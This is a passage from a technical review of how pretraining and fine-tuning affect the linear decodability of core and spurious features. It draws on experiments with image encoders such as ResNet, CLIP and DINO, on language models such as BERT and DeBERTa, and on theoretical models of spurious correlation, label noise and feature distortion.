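Of all these models, those with the best mean accuracy after fine-tuning also had the best core decodability. The relation was nearly linear on Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW.

The network's own worst-group accuracy was a much poorer match. Many Waterbirds models had worst-group accuracies near 20%, with little relation to their mean accuracy. On CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy without a new head was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with a mean accuracy of 95.45%. ConvNext XLarge had a higher mean accuracy, 96.2%, but a lower worst-group accuracy. The ResNet-101 did better on the worst group because it had a better-weighted head, not a better representation.

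Mean accuracy on correlated data predicts how well a probe can decode the bird because a network needs to respond to the birds to score very high. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on Waterbirds, and a network can exceed that only by using the birds as well. Differences in accuracy between good models therefore largely reflect how well they recognize the birds. This reasoning would fail if the correlation were perfect, because a network could then reach 100% without using the core feature.

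The models also differ in their pretraining. A better pretrained encoder probably raises both numbers, so the line does not imply that raising a given encoder's mean accuracy by another half a point would improve its representation of the core feature.

CXR-14 is the exception to the pattern, as new heads seldom improved on the original ones. Only sick patients have a chest drain in these images, so giving weight to the drain does not necessarily hurt performance on other patients. The probe's data is also unbalanced, so the missing line may reflect the probe more than the encoders.

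### CLIP and the DINO family

Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used encoders trained on far more images. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and the version discussed here was trained on two billion image-caption pairs. The DINO models are trained without labels or captions. The first version was trained on ImageNet-1k, DINOv2 on 142 million images, and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion.

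There is good evidence that CLIP represents both the birds and their backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 88.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a CLIP model with Automatic Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the head and needs no group labels for that step. A linear classifier on the model's features can therefore identify the birds with this accuracy even in the worst group.

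The evidence for the background is visual. *HSFM* shifts the CLIP vectors of training images in a direction that makes a linear classifier more robust, then feeds the shifted vectors to an image generator. Landbirds on land become landbirds on water. On a version of CelebA with a stronger correlation, non-blond men become people who look like non-blond women. For this to work, the vector must encode the background in a form that can change while the kind of bird stays the same. The pictures are examples and don't measure the success rate or decodability.

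The most extensive recent test is less encouraging. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, asked how well current models recognize objects in unusual company. They measured what is usual with normalized pointwise mutual information, calculated from 117,266 photographs in the COCO dataset:

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)},$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of photographs that contain object $a$ and $p(a,b)$ the share that contain both. The value is 1 for objects that always appear together, 0 for objects that appear together as often as chance would predict, and −1 for objects that never do. A toaster and a microwave are a typical pair, a toaster and a car an atypical one.

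They then generated photorealistic scenes with one main object and up to five others, all typical or all atypical companions. For the DINO models, they froze the encoder and fitted a linear probe on ordinary COCO photographs to detect 80 kinds of object. Their score is F1, which combines missed objects and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the objects correctly detected, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the objects missed. The gap is the score on typical scenes minus the score on atypical ones, averaged over scenes with zero to four companions. (In scenes with no companions, only the background varies.) For encoders of the same size class, the gap was 19.3 points with DINOv1, 21.5 with DINOv2 and 23.9 with DINOv3.

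In a study on an early version of the scenes, people recognized the main object 98.3% of the time when it appeared alone and 97.3% of the time among objects that never accompany it in COCO. Bad renderings therefore do not explain why a fine-tuned DINOv3's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0% between these two conditions.

The growing gap does not contradict the optimistic conclusions of 2022, because it does not measure core decodability. The DINO probes were trained on ordinary photographs, where the presence of a toaster does predict a microwave, rather than on balanced data. The gap therefore depends on both the representation and the head.

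Gairola and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate them. They kept DINOv3 frozen and changed only the probe's training images, by pasting extra objects into them. They also fine-tuned the whole encoder on images with and without pasted objects.

| DINOv3 encoder | Training images | Typical scenes | Atypical scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | ordinary photographs | 63.5 | 39.6 | 23.9 |
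| Frozen | with pasted real objects | 66.7 | 57.5 | 9.2 |
| Frozen | with pasted real and generated objects | 75.4 | 67.3 | 8.1 |
| Frozen | the same, favouring atypical companions | 74.1 | 68.1 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuned | ordinary photographs | 89.7 | 67.5 | 22.2 |
| Fine-tuned | with pasted real and generated objects | 93.8 | 94.4 | −0.7 |

(The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

Changing the probe's training images while leaving the encoder unchanged removed between three fifths and three quarters of the 23.9-point gap, so most of the gap came from the probe. Generated objects might have helped partly because the test scenes are also generated, but pasting in real objects alone reduced the gap to 9.2 points.

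The rest may lie in the representation. With the same kind of pasted images, the gap was 8.1 points when the encoder was frozen and disappeared when the encoder was trained too. Gairola and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the frozen features contain some of the co-occurrence structure, which a linear head cannot undo. They are rightly cautious, because pasting objects into ordinary photographs doesn't balance the data as DFR does, and a probe trained on balanced data might close more of the gap.

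The gap between the two scores also doesn't show how high either one is. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised the score on atypical scenes from 39.6 to 67.5, but the gap fell only from 23.9 to 22.2 because the score on scenes where the usual correlation holds rose about as much. As on CelebA and FMOW in 2022, training on the target data made the objects much easier to recognize where that correlation fails.

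The effects are also smaller in real photographs than in the synthetic scenes. The frozen DINOv3 had a gap of 8.6 points between COCO photographs with typical and atypical co-occurring objects. Pasting reduced the gap to between 5.7 and 5.9 points but lowered overall F1 by about two points.

The study suggests that more pretraining data does not by itself make an ordinary linear head robust. The gap also grew among models trained on captions, from 10.8 points with CLIP to 14.7 with OpenCLIP. These models classify by comparing images with text, so their scores are not comparable with those of the DINO probes. Larger encoders did help. Among the DINOv3 models tested, the gap fell from 28.1 points for the smallest to 19.8 for the largest, and the score on objects that never appear together in COCO rose from 19.0 to 52.8.

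The trend across DINO versions is harder to interpret because the three versions differ in training method as well as data, and neighbouring versions differ by only about two points. Gairola and colleagues fitted probes to pasted images only for DINOv3, so the growth from 19.3 to 23.9 could mean either that later versions encode objects less separately from their context or that an ordinary probe can exploit the context more easily.

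## Language models before and after training on target data

The before-and-after comparison gave a very different result on text than on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on MultiNLI with two sizes of BERT and two of DeBERTa, a later language model that encodes each word's content and position separately. They fitted one probe for the label and one for negation to each pretrained encoder, trained the network on MultiNLI for five epochs with ERM, and then fitted both probes again.

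| Model | Core before (%) | Core after (%) | Change | Spurious before (%) | Spurious after (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4 | 73.8 | +36.4 | 69.9 | 83.6 | +13.7 |
| BERT-Large | 34.4 | 76.6 | +42.2 | 57.6 | 81 | +23.4 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5 | 82.3 | +23.8 | 77 | 80 | +3 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 84.8 | +23.0 | 66.4 | 68.3 | +1.9 |

Core decodability in the language models rose by 23 to 42 points after training on target data, whereas ResNet-50 gained less than five points on Waterbirds. Before that training, core decodability was barely above chance (33%) in the two BERT models and well above chance in the DeBERTa models.

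A shortage of examples for the probe can't explain the low starting scores. The rarest group in the validation set, entailment with a negation word, has 613 examples, so a subset balanced across the six groups has 3,678, about seven times as many as for Waterbirds. The size of the gain is less certain, because average accuracy over the six groups may have risen by less than accuracy in the worst group.

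### How much the spurious feature gained

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that both features became significantly more decodable in all four models. This is fair for the label in every model and for negation in the BERT models, but too strong for negation in the DeBERTa models, where decodability rose by three points in one and two in the other.

The paper gives no error bars for these scores. Elsewhere it lists the trained BERT-Large with a spurious decodability of 79.0% instead of 81%, so its two figures for the same kind of model differ by as much as DeBERTa-Large gained. Sampling error alone could also be this large, since an accuracy of 67% on a group of 613 examples has a standard error of 1.9 points. The DeBERTa results are therefore compatible with no change in spurious decodability.

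### Training without pretraining

Izmailov and colleagues also trained a BERT-Base from random weights. Its scores help to separate what pretraining contributes from what MultiNLI contributes.

| BERT-Base | Core decodability (%) | Spurious decodability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, not trained on MultiNLI | 37.4 | 69.9 |
| Trained on MultiNLI from random weights | 45.4 | 94.9 |
| Pretrained, then trained on MultiNLI | 73.8 | 83.6 |

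Core decodability is about 4 points above chance after pretraining alone, about 12 points above after training on MultiNLI alone, and 40 points above after both. Pretraining must therefore have given the network much that helps with entailment but that the probe did not detect. This might be the logical relation itself, stored in a form or place that the probe can't access. It might also be something more basic, such as word meanings, from which the network can learn the relation once it has labels. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

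The pretraining text seems to matter much less. A BERT-Base model pretrained on Wikipedia in many languages reached 72% after training, 1.8 points below the version pretrained on English books and Wikipedia.

Negation shows the opposite pattern. The network without pretraining had the highest spurious decodability, 94.9%, but a mean accuracy of only 59.1%. Even without knowing any English, a network can learn that "never" and "nothing" tend to accompany one of the labels.

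### Explanations for the contrast with Waterbirds

There are several plausible reasons why training adds so much on MultiNLI and so little on Waterbirds. Researchers have tested only one at all directly, that the probe reads an unsuitable token before training, and they used other features and datasets.

#### Entailment is a relation

Birds are visible objects that ImageNet-22k labels often name, whereas entailment depends on the relation between two sentences. BERT is pretrained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one passage follows another in a document. Understanding the text helps with both tasks, but neither requires the network to make entailment and contradiction linearly separable in its representations.

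A proper test would fit the same probe to the same encoders for both a relation between sentences and a property of a single sentence, which Izmailov and colleagues did not do. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support, though it covers only single texts, mostly classified by topic or sentiment. It used RoBERTa-large, which is similar to BERT-Large but pretrained on more text. With 512 labeled examples, a linear probe on the frozen final layer averaged 87.2% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 93.2% for a fine-tuned network. This six-point gap is far smaller than the gains on MultiNLI, as one would expect if relations between sentences are the difficulty. But these are mean accuracies with another model and much less training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

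#### Negation is a surface cue

Whether a sentence contains one of four words is a very simple textual feature, and in MultiNLI it helps predict the label. Training could therefore plausibly make this cue easier to decode from the vector that enters the head. The 94.9% result for the network without pretraining supports this, since it shows how easily a network learns the cue from the target data.

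However, this explanation doesn't account for the rise in core decodability, and it wrongly predicts that negation would become much easier to decode in DeBERTa too. A cue can also be obvious in the text without being prominent in the representation. Holstege and colleagues define a simple feature as one that lies along the directions in which the vectors vary most. Whitening, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, raised the worst-group accuracy of their ordinary probes by 13.5 points on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. They suggest that negation may not be simple in this sense, and that a model might need it to judge entailment.

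Learning the core feature of MultiNLI may involve representing the spurious one, negation. In one pair, a lawyer "did not know" in the first sentence and "had no idea" in the second, and the correct answer is entailment. A network that ignored "no" would get this wrong, whereas an image classifier can ignore the water behind a gull and still identify the bird.

The trained models don't fit this idea very well. As core decodability rises across the six networks (the four in the first table, the multilingual BERT and the one without pretraining), spurious decodability falls at every step, from 45.4% core and 94.9% spurious to 84.8% core and 68.3% spurious. (With the alternative figure of 79.0% for BERT-Large, one neighbouring pair is out of order.) The networks that classify entailment best may combine the negation with the rest of the sentence and not separately encode whether one of the four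 words occurred, while weaker networks may retain the cue because they have few other useful features. This pattern doesn't always hold either. The smallest weight penalty that Izmailov and colleagues tried on BERT-Base raised spurious decodability from 83.6% to 90.1% and left core decodability almost unchanged, at 74.6%.

#### The probe reads the wrong token

BERT's classification head receives only the vector of the special first token. Pretraining teaches the network to use this vector to judge whether one passage follows another, but not whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI trains it to use the vector for that second task. Some of the gain in linear decodability could therefore come from information that moved from other tokens to the first one.

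A probe on pretrained BERT-Large had only 57.6% accuracy, in its worse group, at detecting whether the second sentence contained a negation word. Since the word appears in the input, the most likely explanation is that little of this information had reached the vector being probed. Probes at better locations in newer models do far better on a related property. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes in the middle layers of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models distinguish negated from affirmative sentences with perfect accuracy. Probes trained in one language also worked in most of the others tested, so these vectors encode more than the presence of a particular English word.

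Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested whether probing results depend on which token vectors the probe uses. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer) on several tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA). Before and after fine-tuning, they fitted linear probes to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, with one set of probes using the first token's vector and another using the average over all tokens.

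| Model, fine-tuned on CoLA | Gain with the first token (points) | Gain with the average of all tokens (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.73 | 1.45 |
| RoBERTa | 5.35 | 1.74 |
| ALBERT | 3.39 | 0.66 |

(These are averages over the upper half of the layers.)

Between two thirds and four fifths of the gain disappeared when the probe could use every token, and the remaining gains were not a significant improvement over the pretrained model with averaged tokens. Mosbach and colleagues also found that fine-tuning RoBERTa on RTE, a small entailment dataset, improved a probe for the order of two clauses only when the probe used the first token.

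Fine-tuning on movie-review sentiment made swapped words harder to detect with both kinds of vector, by 4.6 and 3.2 points for BERT. Fine-tuning evidently changed the representation as well as moving information between tokens.

Uddin and colleagues provide newer evidence in the same direction. They appended a short phrase with a blank, such as "It was ___", to each text and fitted the probe to the vector at the blank. The model learned in pretraining to predict a fitting word there, so the vector should summarize the information needed to fill the blank. The method raised the average accuracy with 512 labels from 87.2% to 90.1%, about halfway to the fine-tuned network's accuracy. A probe that used 16 such phrases and the top 12 layers reached 92.5%, closing almost nine tenths of the gap without changing the encoder.

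The result was weaker on six other datasets that were not used to design the method. With 8,192 labels, the same large probe closed only 57% of the gap to the fine-tuned network. A more elaborate classifier on the frozen encoder, which also used nonlinear methods, came within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning but was 1.3 points behind networks that Uddin and colleagues had fine-tuned with one of the phrases included. They hypothesize that this remaining gap reflects the part of fine-tuning that adapts the representation.

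None of these experiments used MultiNLI's groups, and the gains that Mosbach and colleagues traced to the token were about 5 points, compared with 40 on MultiNLI. The same share of the MultiNLI gain may therefore not disappear. Fitting balanced probes to the pretrained BERT again, with averaged tokens and at several depths, would settle the question and would take little compute. If core decodability started at 60% instead of 37%, more than half of BERT-Base's gain would have come from the choice of vector.

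### Images versus language

The contrast between image and language tasks rests on a single text dataset. Izmailov and colleagues also trained BERT on CivilComments, after which core decodability was 78.8%. They did not probe the model before training, so it is unknown how much of that decodability was already present in the pretrained model.

Most of the image results also resemble those on MultiNLI more than those on Waterbirds. On CelebA, FMOW and CXR-14, core decodability rose for every model. Waterbirds is the exception among the five datasets with a before-and-after comparison. This may be why Izmailov and colleagues give two accurate descriptions of the MultiNLI results, as similar to the image results in their main text and as a contrast with Waterbirds in their appendix.

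A better distinction may be whether pretraining has already made the core feature linearly decodable at the head. Pretraining on ImageNet-22k does this for birds because the labels include bird species. Pretraining on photographs does it less well for satellite images and X-rays, and pretraining on text does it poorly for entailment.

The differences between the language models fit this reading. Before training, core decodability was 21 and 27 points higher in the two DeBERTa models than in the BERT models of corresponding size. During training, it rose 13 and 19 points less in the DeBERTa models than in their BERT counterparts. Their higher starting scores left less room to improve, which explains part of the difference in gains, but no model came near 100%.

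Other work on text also suggests that not all language tasks need fine-tuning. *To Tune or Not to Tune?* (Peters, Ruder and Smith, 2019) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of two pretrained models on a range of language tasks. Which version did better depended on how similar the task was to the pretraining. The comparison measured accuracy and did not involve groups or spurious features. Uddin and colleagues found that their frozen classifier was competitive on most tasks, but every fine-tuned baseline beat it on CoLA once there were 512 labels. Grammatical acceptability, which CoLA tests, is presumably harder to read from a frozen model than topic or sentiment.

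*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) reports that a word's semantic class in context can be decoded from BERT's word vectors about equally well before and after fine-tuning, so BERT had already learned this feature in pretraining. Accuracy fell very slightly after training on sentiment and rose slightly after training on paraphrase detection, which, like MultiNLI, involves pairs of sentences. This result only roughly parallels Waterbirds, because neither task asks for a word's semantic class. Fine-tuning was therefore less likely to improve that feature than Waterbirds training is to improve the representation of birds.

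Trained models also use different shortcuts on different text tasks. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited surface cues out of sentences and checked whether a classifier's output changed. They confirmed nine of ten candidate cues for BERT trained on MultiNLI and six for RoBERTa, but none on sentiment. This test measures reliance on cues rather than their decodability, but the results are another reason not to generalize from MultiNLI to all language tasks.

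The evidence that language and image models really differ is somewhat stronger for the spurious feature. It became more decodable in all four language models, whereas on images its decodability showed no consistent trend or, on CelebA, often fell. But the rise is clear only in the two BERT models, and the choice of token may explain much of it.

Two experiments could help distinguish between these interpretations. The first would start from a language model already trained on another entailment dataset, which is roughly comparable to using an ImageNet-22k encoder on Waterbirds. If prior exposure is what matters, training on MultiNLI should then add little. The second would use an image task that depends on a relation, such as whether two photographs show the same place. ImageNet labels offer no direct help with such a task, so fine-tuning should add a lot.

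### Larger language models

BERT and DeBERTa are small by current standards, and they read a whole text at once. Most large language models are decoders, which predict each word from the words before it. No study appears to have measured how decodable core and spurious features are in a large decoder model before and after training on target data, although researchers worked on related questions in 2025 and 2026.

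*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training language models further on data with weak or strong spurious correlations. Performance often, but not always, suffered when the correlation was stronger. Performance alone can't show whether the models had lost the core feature or had given it too little weight. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) does use probes, on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and on Gemma. It correlates features such as negation with the property of interest in the data used to fit the probes, so the experiment tests the probes and not what further training does to the model.

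The difference between BERT and DeBERTa suggests that core decodability on MultiNLI would be higher in a large decoder before fine-tuning and rise less during it, though this extrapolates from four small models. Testing this would require probes at several depths, because a decoder's final vector is used to predict the next word and may not encode the relation between the sentences even if the middle layers do.

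## When training fails to build the core feature or damages it

On most of the image and text benchmarks, training with ERM left the core feature at least as decodable as before, but this is not guaranteed. A network may never learn the core feature if a spurious one already predicts the label, and training can degrade good features from pretraining. Much of the evidence comes from artificial data, which lets researchers control how hard each feature is to learn and how often it agrees with the label.

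### Dominoes

Kirichenko and colleagues used their Dominoes images to encourage the network to rely on the spurious feature as much as possible. The top half of each image shows a 0 or 1, which is very easy to recognize. The bottom half defines the label and shows a digit, garment or vehicle, which is harder to recognize. The vehicles come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The two halves match in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The network, a small ResNet-20, started from random weights, without pretraining.

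At 100%, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of object. The network followed the top digit and got the mismatched images wrong.

Kirichenko and colleagues blacked out the top half of the images to check whether the network had learned anything about the bottom half. They note that a black area resembles the digit 1, which has few white pixels, so the network may treat it as a 1 and keep ignoring the object below. They therefore also fitted a linear probe to the encoder's output, using balanced held-out images.

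With perfectly correlated training data, the probe clearly beat the baseline only for the 7s and 9s. The baseline was an encoder that had seen only the top digits. The probe roughly matched the baseline's accuracy of 92.1% for coats and dresses and 61.4% for cars and trucks, where guessing gives 50%. So coats and dresses were decodable, but only the result for the 7s and 9s shows that the network had learned something about the core feature from these images.

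A few mismatched images changed the result. At 99% and 95% correlation, the probe decoded all three kinds of object almost as accurately as a network trained and tested without the top digits.

Results on coloured handwritten digits show the decline in more detail. The label is one of five pairs of digits, and each pair usually appears in a particular colour.

| Training images with the usual colour (%) | ERM, worst group (%) | New head on balanced data, worst group (%) |
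|---|---|---|
| 80 | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 90 | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95 | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 77.3 |

Between 80% and 95%, the network's own accuracy halved, while core decodability fell by only two points. Core decodability dropped substantially only above 95%. Even then, it was 77.3%, far above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes, though some of this may reflect shape information that an untrained network would also preserve.

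The same failure can occur with photographs. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, a new head reached only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, a much larger dataset, the same procedure gave 85.0%.

### Features that training suppresses

Two years earlier, Hermann and Lampinen had reported more pessimistic results in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They generated images of objects with one of ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, and fitted linear probes for all three features to AlexNet and ResNet-50 before and after training. In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training a network to classify one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless probe accuracy was already near 100%. The other two features became harder to decode than in the untrained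 network, an effect Hermann and Lampinen call suppression, though probe accuracy stayed above chance.

When two features each predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, the same order as before training. In some layers of AlexNet, the less well represented feature was harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. Probing an untrained network may therefore be a way to guess, with little compute, which feature will be represented better after training, but the evidence from images covers only two pairs of features.

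Another experiment is more troubling because the network relied on the less predictive feature. Each input was a string of 32 bits. A weighted sum of the first 16 could compute an easy feature, while the hard feature required an exclusive-or (XOR) computation on the other 16, which no weighted sum can do. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples. Even when the easy feature matched it in only 80%, a five-layer network still relied on the easy one. Probes could decode the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Individual input bits remained decodable with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the information needed to compute the hard feature without computing it.

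These results conflict less with Dominoes than they seem to. Suppression means that a feature is less decodable than in the untrained network, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues measured how close a probe could get to the best achievable accuracy. A suppressed feature can still be easy to decode. Both papers find that a hard feature may go unlearned when an easy one predicts the label perfectly. When Hermann and Lampinen had one feature predict the label perfectly and the other imperfectly, the perfect predictor always became more decodable unless it was already at the ceiling. The core feature also became more decodable in Dominoes at 95% and 99%.

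In the bit-string experiment, the core feature was nonlinear and an unreliable predictor, and the network had only 256 training examples. Dominoes does not combine these three conditions. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that networks learn the core feature well in many practical cases. Whether they do so on a given task plausibly depends on how much data there is and how noisy the labels are.

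### How a spurious feature slows learning

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied the role of training time and data. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In the simplest version, the core feature is the product of one set of entries and the spurious feature is the product of another. A product of more entries is harder to learn. The two features agree in a share $\lambda$ of the training examples, so $\lambda = 0.5$ means no correlation. They trained a two-layer network on new random examples at every step, so it had no fixed training set to memorize.

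The simpler the spurious feature, the longer the network generally took to learn the core feature. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay. The strength of the correlation made little difference below a threshold, but above it training time rose steeply.

A short calculation explains the delay. Suppose the network has already learned the spurious feature as well as it can, and nothing else. It then gives the correct label a probability of $\lambda$ when the features agree and $1-\lambda$ when they disagree. With the usual loss, each example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. The matched examples make up a share $\lambda$ of the data and each have a pull of $1-\lambda$. The mismatched ones make up $1-\lambda$ and have a pull of $\lambda$. The total is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, compared with $1/2$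 for a network that has learned nothing and gives both labels equal probability. The pull towards the core feature therefore shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2} = 4\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

Once the network has learned the spurious feature, the gradient that pushes it to learn the core feature falls to 0.19 of its initial value at a correlation of 95%, and to 0.04 at 99%. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the examples where the spurious feature and the label disagree, however few of them there are. A simple spurious feature does more harm because the network learns it sooner, so the gradient toward the core feature shrinks sooner.

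At 100% the factor is zero, which fits the cars and trucks in Dominoes but not the 7s and 9s, presumably because the network learned something about the 7s and 9s before it had finished learning the top digit. The calculation assumes that the network learns the spurious feature first. Qiu and colleagues also tested features that a network can learn in stages, from simple parts to complex ones, and the network learned the core and spurious features at the same time.

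With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly despite the delay, even at a correlation of 99%. On limited datasets, slower learning was associated with worse final performance. That may be why 256 examples were too few for the XOR feature, and why Waterbirds, with 240 mismatched training images, is too small for a network to learn about birds from scratch.

#### Why the spurious feature stays

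Learning the core feature does not necessarily remove the spurious one. Qiu and colleagues explain this with a network whose output is the sum of a core part of strength $\gamma_c$ and a spurious part of strength $\gamma_s$. Its average loss is

$$L = -\lambda \log \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log \phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s), \qquad \phi(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When $\gamma_c = 0$, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is $\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best value falls towards half of that, from 2.2 to 1.1 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and from 0.4 to 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.6$. A network that is very confident about the core feature can therefore still lower its loss slightly by using a strongly correlated spurious one. Qiu and colleagues state that the best $\gamma_s$ goes to zero as $\gamma_c$ becomes infinite, but in that limit the loss is zero for any finite $\gamma_s$,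 so zero is no better than any other finite value.

Consistent with this, the spurious feature in their experiments remained decodable at high correlations long after the network had learned the core feature, even with regularization, but faded when the correlation was about 60%. This supports the earlier suggestion that correlation strength explains why the background stays decodable on Waterbirds while gender often becomes less decodable on CelebA.

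### When the core feature is the noisier one

In Dominoes, the core feature predicts every label correctly. Real labels contain errors, and a spurious feature can be the more reliable predictor. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) argue in *Freeze then Train* that ERM's success depends on which feature is noisier.

In their model, the label is $y = x_1\beta + \epsilon_{\text{core}}$, where $x_1$ is the core feature. During training, the spurious feature is a noisy copy of the label, $x_2 = y\gamma^\top + \epsilon_{\text{spu}}$. At test time only the noise $\epsilon_{\text{spu}}$ is left. If the two noises have variances $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$, the predictor with the lowest training loss gives the core feature a share

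$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

of the weight and the spurious feature the rest. When the core feature is noise-free, $\alpha = 1$. When its noise has twice the standard deviation of the spurious noise, $\alpha = 1/5$.

A low share is a problem if the encoder merges both features into the same entries of its representation. A new head must multiply these entries by five to restore the core feature to full strength, and this also multiplies the noise from the spurious feature. Ye and colleagues prove for a two-layer linear network that if the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after refitting the head approaches at most $1 + \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the best possible error, which is less than double. If the core noise is larger, the error can be many times the best possible.

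How far this applies to real networks depends on whether they merge the core and spurious features. Qiu and colleagues found that largely separate neurons learned the two. A new head can give no weight to the spurious neurons, so the noise should do less damage.

Ye and colleagues tested their prediction by flipping labels. Their version of Dominoes places CIFAR photographs above digits, and they varied the label noise in each half separately from 0% to 20%. They started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and compared probe accuracy before and after ERM training. The change ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. The results got worse both when they made the photographs noisier and when they made the digits less noisy. The effect of the digits is much better evidence for the theory, because wrong labels harm any training and so the effect of noisier photographs was expected.

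On Waterbirds, they varied only the core noise and kept the spurious noise at 5%. The table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting the head. (They defined groups by background alone, so the scores are not comparable with core decodability elsewhere.)

| Core noise (%) | ERM on the whole encoder | A quarter of the features frozen | All features frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.2 |
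| 4 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.6 |
| 6 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| 8 | 88.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| 10 | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Training beat the frozen pretrained features at 4% noise but did worse than them at 6%, so the crossover is close to the theory's prediction of 5%. The prediction was less accurate on CelebA, where the gain from training shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but was still positive at 10% core noise, even though the spurious noise was only 6%. The condition seems to predict the direction of the effect better than the exact point at which training becomes harmful.

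Spurious noise in the original CelebA data is 42%, and Ye and colleagues had to remove many of the non-blond women to lower it to 6%. The standard CelebA benchmark therefore easily satisfies their condition, and they treat the labels of standard Waterbirds as noise-free. The theory would predict gains in core decodability on these two datasets, so such gains provide little evidence about tasks with unreliable labels and a dependable shortcut.

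The third column of the table shows their remedy, Freeze then Train. It finds the main directions of variation in the pretrained representation without using labels, freezes them, and trains the remaining features with ERM. It scores half a point lower when the labels are clean and almost five points higher when 10% of them are wrong. At the highest noise level, though, not training the encoder at all worked slightly better than Freeze then Train.

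### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can do harm even when every label is correct and the pretrained features are perfect. They consider a linear encoder $B$ and a head $v$, with prediction $v^\top B x$ and squared loss.

1. The encoder starts with good features, but the new head starts with random weights or zeros. The first predictions are therefore wrong because of the head.
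2. Fine-tuning reduces the error by changing the head and the encoder together. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ contains their labels, the gradient for the encoder is $\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$.
3. Take a direction $u$ at right angles to every training input, so that $Xu = 0$. Multiplying the gradient by $u$ gives zero, and $Bu$ never changes. Training alters the features only along directions that occur in the training data.
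4. The final head fits the altered features. On inputs that point in other directions, it meets the old features and gives wrong answers.

Suppose the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$ and the encoder computes exactly this sum, so a head of $v = 1$ is perfect. All training inputs have $x_2 = 0$. Training only the head gives $v = 1$. Fine-tuning the head and encoder together, from $v = 0$ in very small steps, instead gives $v \approx 0.79$ and an encoder that computes $1.27x_1 + x_2$. The training predictions are right, since $0.79 \times 1.27 \approx 1$, but the prediction for $(0, 1)$ is 0.79 instead of 1. Changing $v$ alone can't correct this, because the encoder now weights $x_1$ and $x_2$ differently.

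The damage occurs because a misaligned head and the encoder change at the same time. It does not depend on large updates, since the proof assumes infinitely small steps. Stopping early does not prevent it either, because the proof covers every moment of training.

Kumar and colleagues suggest fitting the head first, with the encoder frozen, and then fine-tuning both. In the example, the error is zero once $v = 1$, so fine-tuning then changes nothing. They compared the three methods on ten tests whose images differ from the training images, such as satellite photographs from another continent or drawings of ImageNet objects. Most of the encoders were ResNet-50s.

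| Method | Same distribution (%) | Shifted distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

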